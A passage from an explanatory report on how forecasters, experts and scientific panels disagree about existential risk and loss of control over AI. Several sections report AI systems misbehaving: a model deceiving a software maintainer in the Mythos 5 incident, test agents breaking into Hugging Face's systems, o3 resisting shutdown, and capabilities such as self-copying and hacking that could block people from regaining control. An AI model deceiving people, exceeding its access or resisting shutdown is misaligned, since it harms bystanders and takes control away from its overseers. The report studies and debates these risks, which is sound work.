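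Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement either. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched quite well. Both groups knew the sceptics' arguments that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for concern rests too much on theory. They also knew the concerned group's arguments that alignment is difficult, progress is fast and companies have reasons to hurry. A few participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. People can recite an argument accurately without appreciating how strong it is, but these participants had spent 80 hours on the question, more than almost anyone else ever will.

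### Why the best question closed 5% of the gap

Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

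That sounds hopeless, but much of it is arithmetic. Suppose you think a question has a chance *q* of getting the answer yes. Your present estimate *p* has to be the average of the estimates you would hold after each answer:

$$p = q\,p_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{no}}$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that a forecasting question will resolve yes. The sceptic might go up to 3.37% after a yes and down to 0.41% after a no. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 1%, as they must if the sceptic is consistent. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. People who are nearly certain must therefore expect to stay so, but they can still change their estimates a lot if something happens that they thought very unlikely.

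The two sides also differed on which questions would be most informative. For concerned participants, these were mostly about whether alignment research would succeed, while sceptics wanted evidence that lethal technologies had been developed or that AI systems were seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would have learned much from AI's economic effects over the next few years, though people often argue about them.

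Forecasters can also mean different things by "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, if asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine an AI holding out against governments, while a sceptic may imagine a technicality that barely meets the definition. The dispute over o3's resistance to shutdown roughly followed this pattern.

### An evening at Harvard

Arguments may be more persuasive to people who haven't heard them before. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised common objections, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares,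 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the effect, because respondents chose from seven ranges, and a few people moving up a range can move the median up too. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

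The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate on arrival was ten times as high as that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and did not ask again later, so some of the change may have been temporary or a matter of politeness to the speaker. Still, as in the longer debates, newcomers changed their estimates and people who already knew the arguments mostly did not. This doesn't show that the newcomers' estimates became more accurate. A good sceptical speaker might have moved them just as far in the other direction, which would be useful to test.

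### What has happened since 2022

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
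| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that is far too strong, because it treats the results as independent when better language models lie behind all of them.

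The experts' success with AI also doesn't make their extinction estimates more credible. They expected fast progress in green technology too, and did worse there. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, the superforecasters said $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts may have expected most technologies to advance quickly, and AI was the one that did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assume either that nothing changes or that trends continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use that accuracy to decide whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

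More recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

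### Asking the same people again

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly FRI survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey goes back to the same people, so researchers can tell whether the results changed because respondents changed their minds or because different people answered.

In summer 2025, the panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology like credit cards, 8 is electricity, 9 is agriculture and 10 is the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that when the panel answered again nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between them by about half. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do.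 For example, they expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

Events most likely explain the change, since the panel is a survey and does not make its members argue. FRI publishes the results, though, so some members may have drifted toward the published averages. The scale also measures importance, not danger, so someone could move from 7 to 9 because they expect AI to cure cancer.

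The newest risk figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the panel answered in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, so the group known for scepticism about extinction is, if anything, slightly more worried about ordinary disasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

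| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without assuming either scenario, the experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of the same kind of catastrophe at 5% by 2050. The two groups were different people, so the lower figure doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

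The panel's 23% figure for rapid progress by 2030 can't be used to weight the table's two columns, because it is a forecast of a vote share rather than a probability. FRI had asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" might have thought it almost impossible that rapid progress would be the most popular choice, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that the candidate will win. Picking the closest of three descriptions is also different from saying that the description came true. FRI first reported the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, FRI changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose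 the rapid scenario.

### What the disagreement is about

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will change the world, and events have tested this cause of their dispute better than any other. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides thought it very likely that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% for the concerned, 30% for sceptics) to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Many of the sceptics therefore expect trouble eventually but doubt that it will come this century.

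AI has progressed faster since 2022 than the slower forecasts predicted, and many superforecasters have revised theirs. That should narrow the disagreement about risk, though probably not by much. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that human-level AI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

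Another possible cause is whether people think of AI as a tool or as an agent. Field found that experts' opinions formed two clusters. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned. Of the experts, 37% agreed that future systems would be tools without goals, and 51% expected the drive for self-preservation. These correlations don't show whether people's view of AI affects how much they worry or the reverse.

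The experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026 are a partial test of the view that AI is a tool. The July 2026 incident with Mythos 5 makes it hard to maintain that AI systems only do what people tell them to. But someone who holds the tool view can point out that the model was still working on its assigned exercise, that people stopped it, and that ordinary tools can also injure bystanders. Stronger evidence against this view would be a system that kept pursuing an aim of its own after its task was over, and nobody has reported a clear case.

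The two sides also differ in how far they trust society to respond. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that AI experts understate how many guardrails there will be, while a concerned participant called the leading laboratories reckless. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting an initial release because the models were already out. The suspension shows that a government can act quickly, which gives the sceptics some support, but the concerned side could answer that the government let the release happen first.

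The disagreement also rests on beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and no one has a rule for deciding which one applies to a new technology. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, such as Carlsmith's six-premise argument, because any step could fail. One concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. The resolved forecasting questions can't settle the disagreement, because assuming that little would change worked well in general but badly on AI.

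Finally, each side said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would assume their peers had seen surprising new evidence. That is a sensible way to learn, but if the two camps converge, many people may have moved because their peers did, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than if each had changed their mind independently.

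## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

To judge the risk of losing control of AI well, you would need to know how AI systems work, how training affects their aims, how companies will deploy them, how governments react to trouble, and how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Nobody trains in all of these subjects. Different professions study them, and their answers differ enough that the apparent expert view can depend on which professions you ask.

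### What each profession knows

Machine learning researchers know how to build the systems and how they tend to fail. Many of them have not studied the arguments that surveys ask them to judge. Among the academics in Field's survey, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (Field's summary says 21% of all participants had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% was the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

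Safety specialists know the arguments about AI risk and design many of the tests for misbehaviour. But those in Field's sample knew slightly less than other participants about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning, and people often go into AI safety because they are already worried.

Forecasters have scored track records, but mostly on questions about the next year or two, and superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress. Risk analysts can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it into component failures and looking up how often each occurs. Carlsmith's six premises break down AI risk in a similar way, but their probabilities are guesses. Social scientists study how companies, regulators and the public behave, which bears on whether people would notice a problem and correct it in time, but few of them can judge whether a training method works.

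Field asked participants to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and reported the averages by occupation.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
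| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Across all participants, the average for the first statement was 3.13, which leans slightly towards calling the risks overstated. Giving the three occupations equal weight changes the average of the same responses to 2.80, which leans the other way.

The groups gave similar answers about self-preservation but very different answers about the off switch. So they may disagree less about whether AI systems would resist shutdown than about whether the resistance would succeed. The evidence is thin, though. The safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

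Field also tested whether the arguments change minds by randomly giving each participant one of four texts to read. One was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the texts. With about 22 people per text, though, the study could have detected only a large effect.

### Close up, and one step away

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argued that the people closest to a technology can be less certain about it than the people who use it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement went into them, and had more doubts than the people who merely relied on them. Opponents of the missiles had doubts too. In a rough sketch that isn't based on measurements, uncertainty is high among those closest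 to the technology, falls among the committed users one step away, and rises again further out.

O'Donovan and colleagues apply this idea to AI and conclude that their survey supports the saying "distance lends enchantment", meaning that researchers close to the technology are less certain than the loudest voices in public. That may be true, but the survey doesn't really test it. It shows that researchers disagree with one another, which could happen even if every one of them were certain. On one question, about the use of people's work to train AI, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

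Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, also found that it is often hard to say who produces knowledge and who uses it, and that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. Both problems seem likely with AI. An engineer who trained a model may know less about how it behaves in a bank than the bank's staff do.

If the trough holds for AI, it is a reason to doubt confident people at one remove from the technology, whether they are activists sure of extinction or investors sure that the engineers have everything under control. O'Donovan and colleagues use it to cast doubt on confident talk of catastrophe, but uncertainty among people close to the technology can also be a reason for alarm, as when an engineer doubts that anyone can control the next system.

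### A community with its own forums and funders

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people who work on catastrophic AI risk as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The community maintains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, because the culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

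The funding is concentrated too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Carlsmith wrote his report for this foundation, which also paid for the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters and is Transformer's main funder. Under Miller's test, sources that look separate count for less when they share a funder.

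Publishing habits add to the problem. Safety researchers often put their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum, without waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Other machine learning researchers also rely on preprints. But David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, found that researchers outside universities gave another reason for avoiding the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Skipping those venues is convenient for the researchers, but it makes errors harder to catch.

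None of this shows that the community is wrong. Specialists in most fields know each other, and for years hardly anyone else would pay for this research. The foundation's funding also hasn't produced agreement, since the debate it paid for didn't change the sceptics' views, and the organisers published that result. The community is also partly open to outsiders. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study presented in 2026, maps how researchers with mixed careers connect universities and companies, and describes how their experiments make speculative risks tangible, for instance by producing a small version of the feared behaviour. An outsider should probably give more weight to an experiment that other people can rerun than to the number of insiders who find it convincing.

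### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". One version of this charge is that a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. The industry did not originate the idea, because Wiener and Good were writing about it in the 1960s, before there was an AI industry, but companies could still be amplifying it for gain.

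They also have reasons to play danger down. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer how policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This is anonymous testimony about one company, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that research on safety and reliability is highly concentrated in a handful of companies, so similar filtering at any of them could hide a good deal. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks, which may be because they know more or because they have more to lose.

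Safety groups have their own interests. A non-profit that concluded the danger was small would have trouble renewing grants from funders who think it is large. Critics and some of the people they criticise also have books to sell.

Accusing a company of self-interest doesn't help us decide what to believe if its warnings are dismissed as marketing and its reassurances as a cover-up. It is more useful to ask how likely someone would be to issue a warning without believing it. In an invented example, an executive would have a 60% chance of warning of catastrophe if worried and a 40% chance if not, because warnings attract attention. The warning would raise the odds that the executive is worried by a factor of only 1.5. An employee who would lose money by speaking out might have a 5% chance of doing so if worried and a 0.5% chance if not, so that warning would raise the odds by a factor of 10.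 Even then, we would have learned about what the employee believes, not whether it is true.

### What a signature means

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Superintelligence here means, roughly, AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The statement has since collected 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by another organisation, Ekō. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They also include Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*.

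The list shows that opposition to a race for superintelligence extends well beyond the safety community and across party lines. It can't show why people signed, or what share of any profession agrees, because nobody counted the people who read the statement and decided not to sign. The preamble mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could sign because of unemployment. Someone who puts it at 30% might refuse because they fear a ban would leave the work to less careful people. Mowshowitz (2025), in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, reads the statement as expressing a shared attitude rather than a particular policy.

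The statement makes scientists' agreement about safety a condition for going ahead. It also doesn't assert that scientists agree about the danger, and it leaves open which scientists count. A panel of company engineers might give its approval much sooner than a panel of safety specialists, which might withhold it for decades.

The organisers said they aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the race. Letters suit this aim because people who have kept quiet can see that others share their view. But each new signatory can also see who signed before, which makes letters a poor measure of independent opinion.

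*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of leading AI companies, followed on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved that day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, Willison (2026) quoted a total of 1,324.

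This list is a little more informative about AI developers, because readers can at least compare the number of signatories with the number of people the companies employ. But as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted tools to slow AI development in case that ever became necessary, so someone could have signed without wanting development to stop.

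### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

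The charge of financial self-interest is weaker than usual in Coxon's case. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what it might do under pressure later.

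Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with nearly identical posts by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026, which had about 1 million. Coxon was less senior than some earlier critics and his argument was not new, but the audience had changed. Polls showed that opinion had turned against data centres that spring, and several of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the view counts whether Coxon or Sharma had better evidence.

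Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the extinction scenario absurd but still finds part of Coxon's account useful. Coxon spent about three years at the two companies, so he can testify to what people there think, even if he can't show that they are right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him when giving the estimate of more than 10%, and two other Anthropic safety researchers supported the account. This is good evidence that some well-placed people hold this view, but not of how many do, since colleagues who disagreed had less reason to post. An anonymous poll of everyone at the companies would be a better way to measure how common the view is.

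The warnings also made different claims. Hubinger's figure was for human extinction within ten years. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, in which case "most people could die". He gave no date and no probability that anyone will build such a system. You could accept either claim and reject the other, so it would make no sense to count them as support for the same claim.

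Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes another misunderstanding. People inside a company can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but the public heard it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had given one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of planes. The public's interpretation may be the more sensible guide to which risks to accept, but an aircraft maker would base its estimate on tests and past crashes, which Hubinger can't do.

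### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the most developed alternative to these warnings. They think AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but object to treating it as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Their thesis is partly a description of AI today, partly a prediction and partly advice. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system is dangerous only if people give it access and fail to watch it. They think people can stay in control by using audits, restricted permissions and monitoring.

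A 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, included in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, argues that estimates of the probability of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. O'Donovan and colleagues regard their own survey as support for the view that AI is a normal technology, because the researchers they surveyed worried mostly about what people do with AI. This finding supports the view's description of AI today better than its prediction about future AI, because researchers' main worry today is a poor guide to whether people could control a much more capable system.

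Some critics think the label "normal technology" is misleading. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate a large and growing share of human work, which would hardly be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. That clarification is fair, but it means the word claims less than a casual reader would assume. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the label from the perspective of a critic of AI in education.

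*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have already falsified some of the original essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, and that the essay's account of control is wrong. The original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially people working in teams. To refute that prediction, AI would have to beat the best human teams clearly and repeatedly, not just tie with them.

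The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute provides evidence for both sides. Mythos 5 could reach real people because its testers had allowed internet access, and the lack of monitoring that Ciaran Martin criticised is the kind of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor think people can fix. But the testers were specialists in AI safety and still made the mistake. Slow adoption also didn't protect the software maintainer whom the model tried to deceive, because he had not adopted it.

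In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered a critic who accepted much of their economics, and thought the economic data so far looked normal, but rejected their view of risk. The critic thought AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas, which would justify restricting what companies release. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets out the drawbacks of such restrictions and argues instead for resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. One can consistently expect slow economic change and fast-growing danger, because a cyberattack needs only one capable attacker, while a rise in national productivity needs thousands of firms to reorganise.

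Their latest evidence on the speed of progress is an August 2026 essay, which concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If agents learn to do such research, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay the development of more capable systems, because AI companies can adopt their own tools without waiting for anyone else to reorganise.

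## How scientific panels write down agreement and dissent

To understand a risk, governments ask panels of experts to read the research and write down what it supports. Two panels did this for loss of control in 2026. An international team led by Yoshua Bengio published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February, and a new United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published a preliminary report in July. The reports' main sentences on loss of control make different claims, and neither gives a probability.

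### From scattered papers to one text

A panel's mandate limits what it may write about. Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the first of these reports, and Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, without a vote. The resolution created the other panel and excluded military AI from its work.

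Governments also help choose the advisers and panel members. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the February report. The published list has 29 countries, including China but not the United States, plus the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the UN panel. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*.

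The two bodies then worked quite differently. More than 30 writers drafted the February report. Outside specialists read the early drafts, which the writers combined into a single text. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society all commented on that version. The writers used the comments "where appropriate". Nominees could argue against a sentence but couldn't veto it, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the report.

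The UN panel's members wrote their own report. UN staff helped with the drafting and answered to the members on content. The members first met in March 2026, and they met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas the February team consulted outside experts before publishing.

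Each stage of this work condenses the one before it, which can change the meaning. In its chapter on governance, the UN panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped". In the executive summary, which many more people will read, it writes that such methods "are lacking". The first wording suggests that methods exist but are unfinished, while the second could suggest that there are none. The governance chapter's only reference for the claim is a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three co-authors on designing AI systems that accept correction. A paper from 2015 can't show what engineers were able to do in 2026. The claim may well be true, but the February report, which calls alignment an open scientific problem, would have supported it better.

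Both bodies avoid policy recommendations. At the launch, a journalist asked why the UN panel had not proposed an international body to check AI models before release. Bengio replied, according to the UN transcript, that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. Ressa added that leaving them out makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

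Governments accept these texts only in a weak sense. They asked for the work, helped choose the people who did it and received the results. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know". But no government voted on any of the findings, so a government could still say that it never agreed to them.

### Two claims about losing control

| | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
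|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "loss of control" | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly | Not defined |
| Main claim | Current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control" | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" |
| Likelihood | Expert opinion "varies greatly" | No estimate, but the risk "grows significantly" as systems act more independently |
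| Disagreement among experts | Describes both sides | Describes none on this subject |

The February claim is about what AI systems could do at the time. Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and a system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. They write that a system would have to combine several of these over long periods in the real world, and that systems at the time couldn't do this. Agents lost track of long tasks, for example, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

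The July claim is about what people could do to control systems more autonomous than most in use. Suppose one inspector writes that a zoo's lion cub can't get over the fence, and another writes that the zoo has no fence that would reliably hold a grown lion. Both can be right, and the second isn't necessarily more worried about the cub. Different evidence would also refute them. The first would be wrong if the cub got out, and the second if somebody built a better fence.

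The two texts are compatible, so the change in wording from "not at levels that would enable loss of control" to "lacking" doesn't show that scientists became more alarmed between February and July. Bengio and colleagues also thought it was unclear whether existing research would be enough to prevent misalignment in more capable systems, and the UN panel didn't claim that current systems could permanently escape control.

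AI did change between the two reports, though. The February report's evidence ran to December 2025, and the UN panel's figures ran to May 2026. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would have grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in the six months between those dates.

AI systems' hacking ability jumped too. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That month, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These results bear on the February claim because Bengio and colleagues had named offensive hacking as one way a system could stop people from regaining control. By July, a careful reader could no longer assume that the February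 judgement of "current" systems still held, and the UN panel didn't address whether it did.

In September the UN panel added a third definition. It had examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This is much broader than the February definition. An agent that engineers couldn't reliably stop for one afternoon might qualify under the September definition, but not under the February one if they then regained control easily. In late 2026, whether loss of control had already happened could therefore depend on which definition was used.

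The September text is clearer about the worst outcomes than either earlier report. The panel doesn't predict severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The reader still can't tell how likely the panel's members think severe loss of control is.

### How the climate panel grades its findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988, has had much longer to work on this problem. Its authors grade findings in two ways. *Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. *Likelihood* gives ordinary words a fixed numerical meaning:

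| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything very unlikely is also unlikely. Authors sometimes use extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95% or more.

A fixed vocabulary lets readers follow a judgement from one report to the next. In 2001, the IPCC wrote that greenhouse gases had *likely* caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 it said *very likely*. In 2013 it said it was *extremely likely* that human influence had been the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century, and in 2021 it called it unequivocal that human influence had warmed the planet. Readers can't measure a change in opinion about loss of control this way, because "varies greatly"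 and "are lacking" are not terms on a shared scale.

The IPCC also gives governments a larger role. Scientists write the long chapters, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors can refuse wording that the chapters don't support, and governments accept the chapters without rewriting them. This slow procedure makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary as somebody else's opinion. It also lets politics affect what the summary includes. In 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on cutting emissions, though the figures stayed in the longer report.

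Neither AI body gives governments this power. That probably saves months and keeps ministers from changing the wording, but it makes the findings easier to ignore. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, governments want assessments that take account of political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and bodies that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

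### What the same scale would require for AI

An AI panel that wanted to grade the probability of loss of control would first have to define the event, including its size and date. The probability would be very different under the February and September definitions.

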